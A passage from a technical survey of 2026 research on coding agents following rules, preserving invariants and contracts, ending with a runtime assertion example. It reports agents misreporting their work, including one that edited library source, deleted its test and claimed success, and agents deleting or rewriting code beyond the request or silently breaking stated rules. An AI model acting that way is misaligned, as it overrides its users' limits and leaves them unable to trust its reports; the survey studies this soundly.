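One arm of the experiment is an ordinary session, while the other two fill the model's context with long tool descriptions. Gamage logged each rule separately for only four models. In ordinary sessions, with 30 trials at each length, Mistral Large 3 kept the rules this often:

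| Rule | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 13 | Turn 16 | Turn 20 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Include the incident number | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| No bullet points | 73% | 53% | 37% | 33% | 27% | 20% |
| No code blocks | 100% | 93% | 73% | 77% | 80% | 53% |
| No headings | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 97% | 87% |
| No "however" | 100% | 90% | 97% | 97% | 93% | 100% |
| No first person | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% |

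Compliance with the ban on bullet points fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, while every report still contained the incident number. Anyone checking only for that number would have missed the decline. Qwen 3.5's compliance with the bullet-point ban fell from 60% to 10%. Nemotron's rate fluctuated without a clear trend, and Gemma 4 followed all eight rules in every ordinary session.

The paper's title states this as a general law, which the data don't support. Apart from the ban on bullet points and Mistral's trouble with code blocks, compliance with every prohibition stayed at 87% or higher in all four models. Compliance with some requirements was also poor. Qwen left out the closing tag in more than half of its reports at every length, and Nemotron's use of the incident number started at 37% and rose to 100%.

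Gamage favors the explanation that the policy gets a smaller share of the model's attention as other text accumulates. Another explanation is that models copy their own earlier replies. A reply that includes the incident number sets an example for the next one, but a reply that obeys the ban on bullet points contains nothing to copy, and a reply that breaks it contains bullet points to copy. Gamage acknowledges that the experiment can't fully separate the two explanations. Copying would be a problem in code, because a function that skips the stock check could become the template for the next one.

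All eight rules are about formatting, and Gamage did not test whether models stop following rules with real consequences at the same rate. The trials ran in March and April 2026, and newer models have since overtaken the ones tested. Gamage recommends restating prohibitions every few turns, which is plausible and takes little effort, but did not test this in any of the three arms.

### Rules in a file and rules in conversation

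In *MTAC-IFBench*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build software over several rounds of requests. The 100 tasks average seven rounds and 91 rule checks. Some rules are in a repository file and the rest are in the user's messages, which also add features and sometimes replace earlier rules. Scripts checked the simple rules and other agents judged the rest, and both methods agreed with human reviewers about 92% of the time.

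All eleven models did worse as the work went on. These are the results for four of them:

| Model | Rules kept, turns 1–2 | Rules kept, turns 9–10 | Turns with every rule kept, 1–2 | Turns with every rule kept, 9–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 85.8% | 76.1% | 27.6% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.4% | 76.2% | 19.0% | 2.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.6% | 58.2% | 28.1% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.4% | 49.7% | 4.5% | 0% |

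Forgetting is only one possible reason. By turn 9 the project is also larger, each change has to fit with more earlier decisions, and only the longer tasks get that far.

Compliance with rules in the repository file declined much less over the turns than compliance with rules in the user's messages. Wen and colleagues conclude that important rules belong in the file, which is sensible, although they didn't test the same rule in both places. A rule in the file applies from the first turn, so the code the agent has already written probably follows it. A rule that arrives in turn 6 may require the agent to depart from its own earlier code.

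The models were worse at following a changed rule than a new one, probably because the old version was still in the conversation. If the shop first allows ten reservations per customer and later only five, restating the whole current contract may be safer than sending a one-line correction.

Agents also followed some kinds of rules better than others. They nearly always put files in the right place and used the right character encoding. They did much worse on exact quantities, the order of work steps, and rules that span the whole project, such as naming. A state invariant is more like the project-wide rules, since it holds only if every function preserves it.

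### Why agents miss a rule

Zhu, Lei and colleagues (2026) looked into the reasons in *ANCHOR*. They took 358 tasks based on real GitHub issues and added about eight rules to each, of the kind a developer might give: keep the public interface unchanged, edit only one folder, reproduce the bug before fixing it, report which commands you ran. They then checked both the final code and the record of the agent's actions.

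The strongest system, Claude Opus 4.8 in an agent program called Cline, kept 70.1% of the individual rules. It completed 43.6% of the tasks but passed every check on only 19.0%. So in at least 24.6% of all tasks, it delivered a working fix that failed at least one check.

Adding the rules raised the task completion rate by an average of only 0.7 percentage points across the 14 main pairings of model and agent program, whereas Dente and colleagues found a 30-point drop. ANCHOR's rules mostly limit how an agent works and don't require it to set up a database. An agent can also keep its completion rate up by ignoring the rules.

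The rules that agents kept most often were largely prohibitions and limits, such as those on how much they could change and where, which they kept 66.6% of the time. They did worst on rules that required them to do something extra, and kept only 41.0% of the rules about reporting. This is the reverse of Gamage's pattern. An agent that makes a small edit obeys most limits on its edits by default, whereas a model writing an incident report has to avoid the bullet points it would normally use in every paragraph. In both experiments, as in Tang's, whether a rule says "always" or "never" seems to matter less than whether the model would have behaved that way anyway.

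Zhu and colleagues sorted 20,726 failures by apparent cause:

| Apparent cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| The agent did not notice the rule | 38.2% |
| It ranked the rule below something else, usually a working fix | 21.9% |
| It followed the rule only in part | 14.5% |
| It misunderstood the rule | 13.3% |
| The agent program got in the way, for example by cutting off text | 6.9% |
| The rule was beyond the model's ability | 5.2% |

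A language model assigned these labels afterwards, from the text of each rule and the judge's explanation of the failure. An agent that overlooks a rule can leave the same record as one that decides not to follow it without saying so, so the split between the top two rows is a guess. The low figure for ability is more believable, since these rules are rarely difficult to follow.

The causes also varied with the type of rule. The most common label for workflow and testing rules was that the agent had not noticed the rule, while for limits on the scope of a change it was that the agent had prioritized something else. If the labels are right, repeating a frame condition may not help much, because the agent already knows about it and prefers an easier fix. A check that rejects the edit would work whether the agent missed the rule or chose to break it.

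### Whether instruction files improve the work

Controlled trials have mostly not found that instruction files improve agents' work, at least when success is measured by tests. Such files should presumably help if agents follow them more reliably than instructions given in conversation.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study. It compared four agents working without an instruction file, with one the agent had generated, and with one the repository's developers had written. The tasks were 300 from SWE-bench, whose repositories have no such files, and 138 new ones from 12 repositories that do. Generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5 points on SWE-bench and 2 points on the new tasks, where developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. All three differences could easily be chance, though the developers' files did significantly better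 than the generated ones.

The files also raised running costs by more than 20% on average, because the agents followed them and so explored and tested more. *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* (2026) points out that the trial can't identify which kinds of instruction raise costs, because it treats each file as a whole.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, tested newer models on 17 tasks from three repositories. Claude Code succeeded in 24 of 45 runs without an instruction file and 25 of 45 with one, while Codex succeeded in 30 of 51 without and 29 of 51 with. The near misses suggest why the file made little difference. In one, the agent built a complete optimisation pass with a bug that no fact in an instruction file would have prevented. But the trial was small, and Khatri's simulation found that it would have detected even a 30-point effect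 only 57% of the time.

An instruction file can still change how an agent works. In one of Khatri's repositories, the file warns that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 2.4 times per task attempt instead of 3.7 and finished in about a quarter less time. This result comes from five tasks, but an earlier trial by Lulla and colleagues, which Khatri cites, also found that agents worked faster with an instruction file.

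These trials measure the wrong outcome for someone who wants to preserve an invariant. The tests that come with a bug fix seldom check a repository's standing rules, so an instruction file might prevent many silent violations (broken rules that no test catches and the agent doesn't report) without raising the success rate. Neither Gloaguen and colleagues nor Khatri counted such violations.

Gloaguen and colleagues recommend that instruction files include only requirements that the repository's other documentation omits, such as unusual conventions. The shop's invariant would qualify if nobody had written it down elsewhere. Most instruction files seem to contain few such requirements. *How Do Developers Maintain and Evolve Their Agents' Instructions?* (Voria, Cannavale and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 2,300 files that found developers rarely specify non-functional requirements,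 such as security or speed.

### Rules that have gone out of date

A rule in an instruction file lasts longer than one given in conversation, but it can become outdated when the code changes. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites a survey of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of instruction files never changed after their first version. It also cites a scan of 356 public repositories, which found possible references to missing code in the instruction files of 23.0% of them. This happens in well-maintained projects too. For 13 days after Supabase, a database company, moved its dashboard to version 19 of the React library, one of its instruction files still listed version 18.

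Xu and Wu tested what agents do in this situation by building 40 small Python projects. In each one, the existing code consistently used one set of conventions and the instruction file prescribed another, such as `print` instead of `logging`. Each convention was the outdated one in some projects and the current one in others, so a model's bias toward one convention couldn't determine the result. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol then added a feature to every project.

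The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices and the code in only 4.2%. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. The exceptions were mainly choices about how to handle money and configuration, where it followed the file less than half the time. Codex CLI mentioned the conflict in only two of its 80 runs. It rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of the 80 runs, removing a median of 198 lines, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

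Xu and Wu attribute this to how the text reaches the model. The agent program delivers the instruction file as an instruction and source code as tool output. Developers train models to give tool output lower priority so that a malicious web page or file can't control them. The model therefore gives an outdated description in the instruction file priority over the code itself.

The remedy was a one-sentence rule in the user's own instruction file: where documentation and code disagree, the agent should "follow the conventions used in the existing code" and report each conflict. The share of choices that matched the code rose to 91.4%, the rewrites stopped, and all tests passed in all 160 runs.

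In all 40 projects, however, the file was wrong and the code was right. For an invariant, the code is often wrong and the file right. If the file contains the rule that reserved must not exceed total, but an old function oversells, an agent that gives precedence to the code might copy the bug. The sentence covers only conventions, but an agent may interpret that word more broadly than the writer intended. Xu and Wu distinguish a description such as "we use print", which an agent can check against the code, from a rule such as "run the tests before you commit". A contract clause is a rule in this sense, and a cautious version of the sentence would explicitly exempt it.

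Deleting a doubtful convention may be better than leaving it in. In an experiment by Mohammadi and colleagues, agents chose the better implementation every time when the written standard agreed with the code, 33% of the time when there was no standard, and never when the standard prescribed the worse implementation. The figures come from *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026), which studied a less visible kind of damage.

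One study took three instruction-file lines that had actually gone out of date in open-source projects and ran Claude Code on 22 bug-fixing tasks with each line left stale, corrected or removed, for a total of 732 runs. One line gave a test command for a folder that no longer existed, and agents used it in 78 of 80 runs. The command found no tests, but the shell reported success because the agents had piped the output through another program to shorten it. In 19 of the 40 runs with Claude Sonnet 5.5, the first check of the fix ran no tests.

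The agents usually recovered within a few steps and fixed the bug in 79 of the 80 runs. Sonnet made about two extra tool calls per run because of the stale command. Deleting the command didn't reduce that number, since Sonnet then had to work out how to run the tests. Another stale line, which gave the location of some code, had no effect because none of the tasks needed it.

No agent repaired the instruction file in any of the 732 runs. Agents mentioned the problem in their final message to the user in only 21 of the 133 runs that used an outdated path. The harm was slight here because each project had other tests the agent could find. If the stale command were the only check on an invariant, an agent could report that the check had passed when it had tested nothing.

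### Turning the file into checks

If an agent may overlook a rule or rank it too low, a program can check the rule instead. ContextCov, which Sharma (2026), in *CONTEXTCOV*, describes, converts an instruction file into such checks:

1. It splits the file into separate rules and keeps the headings above each one. "Use pytest" under "Backend" and "Testing" applies to backend tests only.
2. A language model rewrites each rule so that it makes sense alone, then sorts it by what it governs: commands, patterns in the source code, the structure of the program, or a design principle that takes judgment.
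3. Another model writes a short Python check for each rule. For a design principle, it writes guidance for a model that will act as judge.
4. While the agent works, the checks run on its commands and edits, and each violation produces a message that names the rule.

ContextCov checks commands by putting a small wrapper in front of programs such as `npm`. For example, Microsoft's instruction file for its VS Code editor forbids `npm run compile`. If an agent tries to run it, the wrapper blocks the command and returns an error message with the rule and the approved alternative. The model acting as judge can only issue warnings.

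Sharma tested this on 300 SWE-bench tasks from 12 repositories. Since those repositories had no instruction files, a model wrote them from the projects' existing guidelines and settings. ContextCov produced 788 checks. GPT-5.2 then did every task three times, with up to five rounds of correction where there was feedback:

| What the agent received | Patches with no detected violation | Tasks solved |
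|---|---|---|
| Instruction file only | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| File, plus reviews by another model | 50.3% | 52.3% |
| File, plus ContextCov | 88.3% | 57.3% |

The checks did not stop agents from solving tasks, and the small gain is statistically significant. The compliance figures need more caution because they were scored by ContextCov's own checks, and agents that had been correcting their work against those checks were bound to do well on them. The 50.3% is also doubtful because the paper reports the same count, 151 of 300, for the reviewing model's own verdict on those patches, which may be a mix-up.

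The checks also raise false alarms. When ContextCov ran on the repositories' existing code, it flagged 5,435 violations. Human reviewers agreed with 82.8% of a random sample of 384, so about one alarm in six was false. Sharma did not measure how many real violations the checks missed. Some false alarms occur because ContextCov deliberately reads ambiguous rules strictly. For example, it enforces "Use pnpm" by blocking three rival package managers throughout the repository, even if the author meant only one folder. An agent may do something worse to get past a false alarm, such as deleting the feature that triggers it.

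A check can go out of date as easily as the sentence it came from. ContextCov regenerates a check when someone edits that part of the file, but not when only the code changes. Sharma sees an advantage in this, since someone must decide whether the rule or the action is wrong when a check blocks an agent. That works only if the check fails. In *Who Keeps the Spec Honest?*, Eisele (2026) describes changing a shopping-cart policy from 30 to 90 days in the design document. The old tests all passed because both they and the code still used 30 days.

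ContextCov is also limited in the rules it can enforce. It examines commands, source text and the connections between modules, so it could enforce the shop's structural rule that only the stock module may write to the stock table. It does not run the shop's code to check whether reserved ever exceeds total.

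## What agents break when they change existing code

ContextCov can stop an agent from running a banned command, but most of what a repository does isn't covered by any written rule. Suppose an agent adds refunds to the shop, and afterwards `reserve` accepts orders it used to refuse. The owner may have told the agent to leave reservations alone. If not, the stock check in `reserve` may have made the rule obvious to anyone who read it, or only the owner may have known the rule. The shop oversells in all three cases, but the agent broke a specification only in the first, and even then it may have tried to follow the rule and made a mistake.

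Most studies of this kind of damage don't separate these cases. They also tend to count what broke without recording whether the agent told anyone, so the evidence on disclosure comes only from a few individual runs.

### Edits beyond the request

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gave agents small tasks in real Python repositories and recorded what else they changed. The 7,427 tasks include completing one function, moving a function to another file, deleting a file, and running a function to report the result. The prompts average 19 tokens (words or pieces of words) and state no limits, so an agent has to infer from the size of the request that it should leave everything else alone.

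The main experiment paired three agent programs with three models each, and also included Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5. All the models date from 2025. Each of the ten pairings did 1,000 tasks. The table gives the lowest and highest rates among them:

| What the agent changed unasked | Completing a function | Moving or deleting code | Running or testing a function |
|---|---|---|---|
| The function's signature | 0–3.3% | 0–4.5% | 0–0.5% |
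| The function's body or description | 2.2–59.3% | 3.5–38.0% | 0–3.5% |
| Other code in the same file | 0.2–21.5% | 3.5–17.5% | 0–3.5% |
| Unrelated existing files | 0–3.2% | 0–21.5% | 0–30.0% |
| Files it deleted | 0–0.5% | 3.5–24.0% | 0–3.5% |
| Installed packages and other settings | 0–10.0% | 1.0–15.5% | 0.5–53.0% |

Agents nearly always left function signatures unchanged. In one exception, GPT-5 changed the parameters of a function called `fib` from `fib(cv=1, lv=0)` to `fib(cv=None, lv=None)` while filling in its body. Calling `fib()` returns 1 in both versions, but `fib(lv=5)` returns 6 in the original and 1 in the new version. A caller that relied on the old default for `cv` would therefore get a wrong number and no error.

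The 59.3% in the second row counts only changes to the docstring, the description at the top of the function. It leaves out changes to the body because the task was to complete the function, which required the agent to write the body. Rewording a docstring doesn't change what the program does, so the figure is less alarming than it looks. It matters more if the docstring contains the contract, because then the agent has rewritten the contract it was supposed to meet.

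The 38% figure understates the problem because it averages four kinds of task, two of which only delete files. When GPT-5 had to move a function to another file using the OpenHands agent program, it altered the function 76% of the time. The measure compares code without running it, so some of these changes may have been harmless.

Most of the deletions come from one kind of task, where the agent had to find and remove a file that didn't belong in a folder. GPT-5, running in the agent program smolagents, deleted a file it should have kept in 92% of these tasks. It had permission to delete something but chose wrongly, which is a different fault from doing something the request didn't allow.

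The last row is the least reliable. A language model judged whether agents had changed their environment, and it agreed with human reviewers on 92.5% of a sample. But Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, was −0.01, so the agreement was no better than chance. Do and colleagues attribute the low kappa to how rare such changes were in much of the data. Still, nobody has shown that the judge can detect these changes, so the 53% is doubtful. The figures for modified and deleted files are much more reliable because they come from comparing the repository before and after.

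A low rate of changes to unrelated files can also mean that the agent hardly did anything. With the Agno program, Gemini 2.5 Flash modified unrelated files in only 2% of the running and testing tasks, but it failed 97.5% of them. With OpenHands, it modified unrelated files in 30% of the tasks and failed half.

Do and colleagues didn't measure whether agents disclosed their changes, but they print some of the runs. In one, the prompt asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to test a function in boto, a library for Amazon's cloud services. The agent edited two of the library's source files to get its test to run, deleted the test, and reported that it had tested the function successfully. In another, the same model only had to run a function in sumy, a library that summarises text. It overwrote one of sumy's source files with dummy content, ran the function, deleted the file while cleaning up, and reported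 success. The paper abridges both final messages, so the full versions may have said more, but a user who read only those claims would not know that any source code had changed.

### The same tasks with the limits stated

In a follow-up, Do and colleagues added twelve rules to the prompt. One reads "Limit all changes strictly to what the task requires", and others tell the agent to preserve existing behaviour and to delete files only when the task clearly requires it. From here on, an unrequested edit does break a stated rule. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash:

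| Share of tasks | smolagents, no rules | smolagents, rules | OpenHands, no rules | OpenHands, rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature changed | 1.9% | 1.1% | 1.9% | 1.3% |
| Body or description changed | 11.9% | 11.7% | 16.9% | 18.6% |
| Unrelated files modified | 5.3% | 4.8% | 15.2% | 10.7% |
| Files deleted unasked | 3.3% | 5.0% | 7.0% | 4.5% |
| Task not completed | 32.1% | 44.0% | 40.1% | 46.9% |

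The rules reduced some violations but left others unchanged or slightly worse, and agents completed fewer tasks. In OpenHands, the agent still modified unrelated files in more than a tenth of tasks after the prompt told it not to. These results come from one fairly old model, though, and the rules were general. A specific rule such as "Change only `stock.py`" leaves an agent much less to interpret than "what the task requires".

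Changing the agent's tools worked better. Do and colleagues built a tool that replaces the body of one named function and leaves the rest of the file unchanged. They also built four tools for tracing, extracting and removing code. A second model then chose the tools and rules that suited each task. In smolagents, unrequested changes to bodies and descriptions fell from 11.9% of tasks to 0.3%, and signature changes stopped. In OpenHands, unrequested changes to bodies and descriptions fell only from 16.9% to 10.7%, because the agent could still bypass the new tools with its ordinary editor and command line.

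### Broken invariants in failed patches

Counting changed files and functions reveals little about whether the program's data still obeys its rules. *OmniCode*, a benchmark by Sonwane, Tu and colleagues (2026), is more informative because it sorts faulty patches by what is wrong with them. One category covers broken contracts and invariants. Its examples include saving related data in several steps that can fail halfway, changing the order of a multiplication where order matters, and altering a default value or the order of results without reason. A separate category covers deleted safety checks, such as a test that a user's account is active. A patch that removed the stock check from `reserve` would belong in this second category.

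Sonwane and colleagues report "a significant number" of patches in the category of broken contracts, although needless changes were the most common fault. Neither finding is strong evidence of how often working agents break invariants, because the sample was 100 Python patches that the researchers already knew to be wrong. They had collected failed attempts, mostly by small models such as Llama 3 8B, and had also asked a model to plant bugs in correct patches. Another model sorted the patches into categories. The broken-contracts category combines explicit and implicit rules, so it doesn't show whether anyone had stated the rule that a patch broke, and it doesn't cover disclosure.

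### Refactoring under a stated contract

Refactoring means reorganising code without changing what it does, so preserving behaviour is part of the task. In *FRONTIERREFACTOR*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026) asked six models from that year, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, to speed up 60 pieces of working code. Half the tasks required changes within the existing code, and half required a rewrite in Rust or Go, which usually run faster than the original languages.

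The task file allows the agent to redesign the internals but not to change public signatures or any behaviour that callers can see. The existing code defines the right result for every input, with a tiny tolerance for rounding. Hidden checks compared the old and new versions' return values, exceptions, printed output and exit codes, and the agent failed if any of them differed.

Of 1,080 submissions, 306 failed these checks. The table shows the share that kept the behaviour, by the size of the code:

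| Type of change | Small routine | Module | Package | Whole repository | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the existing code | 79.6% | 87.5% | 86.5% | 95.4% | 86.5% |
| Rewrite in another language | 64.2% | 65.0% | 32.6% | 74.1% | 57.0% |

Even when agents stayed in the same language and had the rule in writing, they broke it about one time in seven. Many of these breaches look unintentional. In one task, an agent rewrote Python code that handles network addresses and satisfied 1,564 of 1,567 assertions, failing only on some obscure rules about subnet masks. It probably would not have come that close if it had ignored the contract.

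The agents did much better with explicit bans. The task files also prohibited unauthorised libraries, tampering with the tests and saving results from one trial for the next, and an automated audit found no violations in the 1,080 runs. A ban specifies what to avoid, whereas an agent told to "preserve the behaviour" has to work out what that behaviour is, including details such as subnet masks. The agents may also have had little reason to do the banned things.

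The top models kept the behaviour in all three attempts on 65.0% to 73.3% of tasks. They passed about 80% of single attempts, so if failures were randomly distributed across attempts, they would have passed all three on only about half the tasks. The failures must therefore cluster on particular tasks, and a second attempt at one of those is likely to fail too.

Another 445 submissions preserved the code's behaviour but gave no measurable speedup, and 208 of those were slower than the original. In one, the agent kept the exact behaviour of a buffer that collects data before writing it, but added unnecessary locking, and the code ran at about 95% of its original speed.

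An agent asked to make code faster may also give up guarantees that checks of this kind rarely cover. Suppose the shop saves each reservation to disk before confirming it to the customer. An agent could make this much faster, without changing any return value, by keeping reservations in memory and saving them once a minute. The difference would appear only after a power cut, when the shop could lose up to a minute of confirmed reservations. People could argue about whether that counts as behaviour visible to callers. A clause requiring confirmed reservations to survive a crash would settle the question, but checking it takes a test that kills the program just after a confirmation and then inspects the disk.

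*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) includes 70 refactoring tasks meant to make code tidier. If tests were the only criterion, each model compared would have passed 60–80% of these tasks. Some of the tests check the new interface, so not every failure means the model broke old behaviour.

In one of their examples, the instructions did state the rule that an agent broke. The task concerned k6, a tool for testing how much traffic a website can take. The agent had to replace two methods with a single one that runs source code and, if called again with the same identifier, returns the stored result of the first call. It also had to remove an old method and two of its fields. Claude Sonnet 4.6 added a new method that ran the code again on every call, and it left all the old parts in place. The hidden test that calls the method twice failed in all three trials. Claude Opus 4.7 did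 the same task correctly.

Neither benchmark scores whether an agent admitted a fault. Such a score would have been useful in the k6 example, where the agent could easily have seen and mentioned the leftover method.

### What agents' own tests leave out

An agent could catch some of this damage itself by writing tests for what must stay the same. Raghavendra and colleagues gave agents 90 test-writing tasks and ran the resulting tests twice, first on the working code and then with the tested function replaced by a stub that does nothing. They found that the agents tested what a function should do, but seldom what it should not do or what it should leave unchanged.

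Testing that something stays unchanged is hard to do well. One task concerned a function in paperless-ngx, a document management program, that processes a mailbox according to a rule. GPT-5.4 tested it on a mailbox whose messages had all been read, so there was nothing to process. It asserted that the function returned 0, that it made no calls to the mail server's marking function, and that both messages were still there, but a function that does nothing would also pass these checks.

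The reference tests use situations where something has to happen. In one, the function deletes two of the three messages in a mailbox. A test like this can also cover the frame condition by checking that the right message remains and that its contents haven't changed.

*OmniCode* also measures this weakness. It counts an agent's tests as successful only if they pass on the correct fix and fail on each of several plausible wrong ones. The best result across its three programming languages was 25.0%, by DeepSeek-V3.1 on C++ code. That score would have been 43.8% if the tests had only needed to pass on the correct fix. Many tests that pass on correct code would therefore also pass on a wrong edit.

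Agents also don't always run a project's existing tests. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the agents ran the test suite in only 18.7% of runs, although some of the smaller routines may not have had one.

### Adding proofs without changing the program

Sometimes the requested change should have no effect on how the program runs. VeriFast, a verifier for C and other languages, tracks which parts of memory a function may use. Its proofs need many annotations inside the code, such as loop invariants, which do not affect the running program. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026) asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o to write these annotations for 303 functions. They supplied the intended behaviour in three forms, one in prose and two as formal contracts, which gave 2,727 results. All three models are well behind current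 ones, and each had one attempt per task, without seeing the verifier's output.

The models changed the code's behaviour in 246 results, or 9.0%. In 143 of these, the new code didn't compile, which anybody would notice at once. The ones to worry about are another 102, less than 4% of all the results, that had small changes in meaning, such as an added or deleted `if`.

The contracts held up about as well. Fan and colleagues report that 92% of them kept their intended behaviour, counting 87% that stayed equivalent and 5% that became stronger. They don't separate stronger postconditions, which are safe for callers, from stronger preconditions, which are not under Liskov and Wing's rule. The researchers also disagreed quite often about how to classify the contracts, especially those that started from prose.

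Models kept the intended behaviour in 97% of cases when they received a formal contract and in 83% when they received prose. Of the 116 contracts that became weaker, 114 came from prose. But with prose, the model had to write a formal contract rather than preserve one, so many of these are failures to translate a description correctly. Either way, someone handing code to an agent is better off supplying the clauses that matter in their final form.

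None of this shows that the models disregarded instructions, because Fan and colleagues had allowed them to change both the code and the contracts. Some programs can't be verified otherwise. A stricter prompt, or a check that the code is unchanged once the annotations are removed, would rule out unwanted edits but leave those programs unverified.

### Damage that builds up

In all of these experiments, the agent starts each task from sound code, whereas an agent that maintains a project starts from the code it left last time. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of maintenance by reconstructing the history of seven open-source projects as 98 development goals, or milestones, some of which depend on others. A milestone averages 570 lines of code. Agents worked through the milestones in sequence and built each one on their own earlier work.

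The score combines how much of the new functionality an agent delivered with how well it avoided breaking the old. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 38.03%, whereas frontier models score over 80% on isolated tasks. No model fully completed more than 13.37% of the milestones. Agents kept adding features at a steady rate but failed to keep existing ones working. Deng and colleagues describe a snowball effect in which early bugs spread to later tasks that depend on them, and errors pile up faster than the agents can fix them. Newer models have since overtaken those tested, so the percentages may be out of date, but the snowball effect doesn't depend on a particular model.

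The agents here broke the general rule that old features should keep working. An agent can infer this rule from the repository, and the agent wrote some of those features itself. The scores come from tests, so they can't show whether an agent knew about the damage or mentioned it.

The shop shows how a small omission can spread. It has 10 units, of which 7 are reserved, and a leaking roof has just ruined 2 of the others. Three tasks follow:

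1. Staff ask for a way to mark units as damaged. The agent adds a `damaged` field and a screen for it. It doesn't touch `reserve`, which still calculates the free stock as total − reserved, or 3, although only 1 unit is fit to sell.
2. Customers ask for bulk reservations. The agent copies the calculation from `reserve` and writes a test that expects 3 free units.
3. A supplier wants a daily report of free stock. This time the agent notices the `damaged` field, subtracts it, and writes a test that expects 1.

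Every test passes, but the program now has two definitions of free stock. If someone then asks the agent to fix `reserve` and `reserve_bulk`, the correct fix makes the test from the second task fail. An agent that treats its earlier test as the specification will undo the fix.

### Tasks that change the invariant itself

The first of those tasks looked like a new feature, but it also replaced the shop's invariant. The old rule was reserved ≤ total. Once units can be damaged, it has to be

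reserved + damaged ≤ total

A request that requires `reserve` to refuse orders it used to accept conflicts with a standing instruction to preserve existing behaviour. Any test that expects the old behaviour must then fail, so a benchmark that counts every newly failing test as a regression would mark the correct edit as wrong.

What can go wrong depends on whether the new invariant is stronger or weaker than the old one. The rule about damaged units is stronger because it implies the old rule, reserved ≤ total. Code that relied on the old rule can still do so, but code that writes to the stock record may break, because every function that adds to `reserved` or `damaged` must now respect the tighter limit.

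Existing data may also violate the new invariant. If the shop has reserved 9 of its 10 units when staff discover that 2 are damaged, the invariant is false before the new code runs. Cancelling a reservation would make it true again, but if the shop also has a rule that it can't cancel confirmed reservations, no edit can satisfy both clauses. Somebody at the shop has to decide whether to disappoint a customer or order another unit. An agent that settles this in a data-conversion script makes a business decision that the owner may never hear about.

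Now suppose the shop decides to overbook by up to 2 units, as airlines do, because some customers never turn up. The new rule, reserved ≤ total + 2, is weaker than the old one, so all the existing data satisfies it, and so does everything the old functions produce from that data. This time, the change can break code that only reads the record. If 11 units are reserved and the total is 10, a web page that displays total − reserved will show −1 units available, and a packing program may work only if every reservation has a unit on the shelf. The agent may not have edited the files for either one, in which case a reviewer who reads only the edit will miss both problems.

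A task of this kind should therefore say which clause it replaces and which ones still apply:

```
replace:  reserved <= total
with:     reserved + damaged <= total
keep:     a refused request changes nothing
          a confirmed reservation stays until the
          customer cancels it or collects the goods
report:   any stored item that breaks the new rule
```

The agent then has to find every function that depends on the old clause, and the evidence from refactoring is discouraging. Raghavendra and colleagues compared the files that agents edited with those that the reference solution changed. In a meaningful share of tasks, even the best model missed places that call the altered code. Do and colleagues print a run in which an agent had to move a function and keep everything that used it working. The agent read two of the five relevant files before it started editing. When an agent changes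 an invariant, the files it hasn't read could include the web page that shows −1.

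## Checking contracts while the program runs

With runtime assertion checking, an agent that has read only two of five relevant files can still learn that it has broken something in the other three, provided someone runs the code on an input that makes it violate a contract.

### One checked call

This Python wrapper checks the shop's bulk-reservation function against its contract:

```
def checked_reserve_bulk(item, lots):
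    assert lots and all(isinstance(n, int) and n > 0
                        for n in lots), "precondition"
    assert item.reserved <= item.total, "invariant on entry"

    old_reserved, old_total = item.reserved, item.total
    wanted = sum(lots)

    result = reserve_bulk(item, lots)

    expected = old_reserved + wanted if result else old_reserved
    assert item.reserved == expected, "postcondition"
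    assert item.total == old_total, "frame condition"
    assert item.reserved <= item.total, "invariant on exit"
    return result
```

It works in four steps:

1. Evaluate the precondition and the invariant before anything changes.
2. Save the old values that later clauses mention.
3. Run the function.
4. Evaluate the postcondition, the frame condition and the invariant.

Suppose we run the agent's first version of the function, which compares each lot separately with the free stock. Of the 10 units, 7 are reserved, and a customer requests two lots of 2. The request meets the precondition, and the wrapper saves the reserved count, 7, and the total, 10. The function returns True and leaves 11 units reserved. The postcondition holds, since 7 + 4 = 11, and the total is still 10. The last check fails because 11 is more than 10, and Python raises an error.

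Under Meyer's division of duties, the caller is at fault if the precondition is false. The function is at fault if the postcondition or frame condition is false, or if the invariant held on entry but not on exit. If the invariant was already false on entry, something other than the caller or the function broke it, perhaps an old script that writes directly to the stock record. Without the entry check, a failed exit check would look like a fault in `reserve_bulk` even if the invariant was broken before it ran.

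Saving old values is easy to get wrong. To check that `withdraw` adds exactly one entry to an account's history, a programmer might write `old = account.history` before the call. In Python, that line gives the same list a second name, so the new entry appears under both names and comparing them shows no change. The programmer has to copy the list or save its length.

The wrapper's frame check covers only `total`, so a function that changed the item's price would pass. The wrapper also leaves out the goal, so a function that rejected every request would pass.

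A failed check doesn't repair anything, so the stock record still shows 11 units reserved after the error. If the reservation runs inside a database transaction, the error can cancel the whole change. Many databases can also enforce the rule through a constraint such as `CHECK (reserved <= total)`, which rejects a bad update from any program.

### Halfway through an operation, and with two threads

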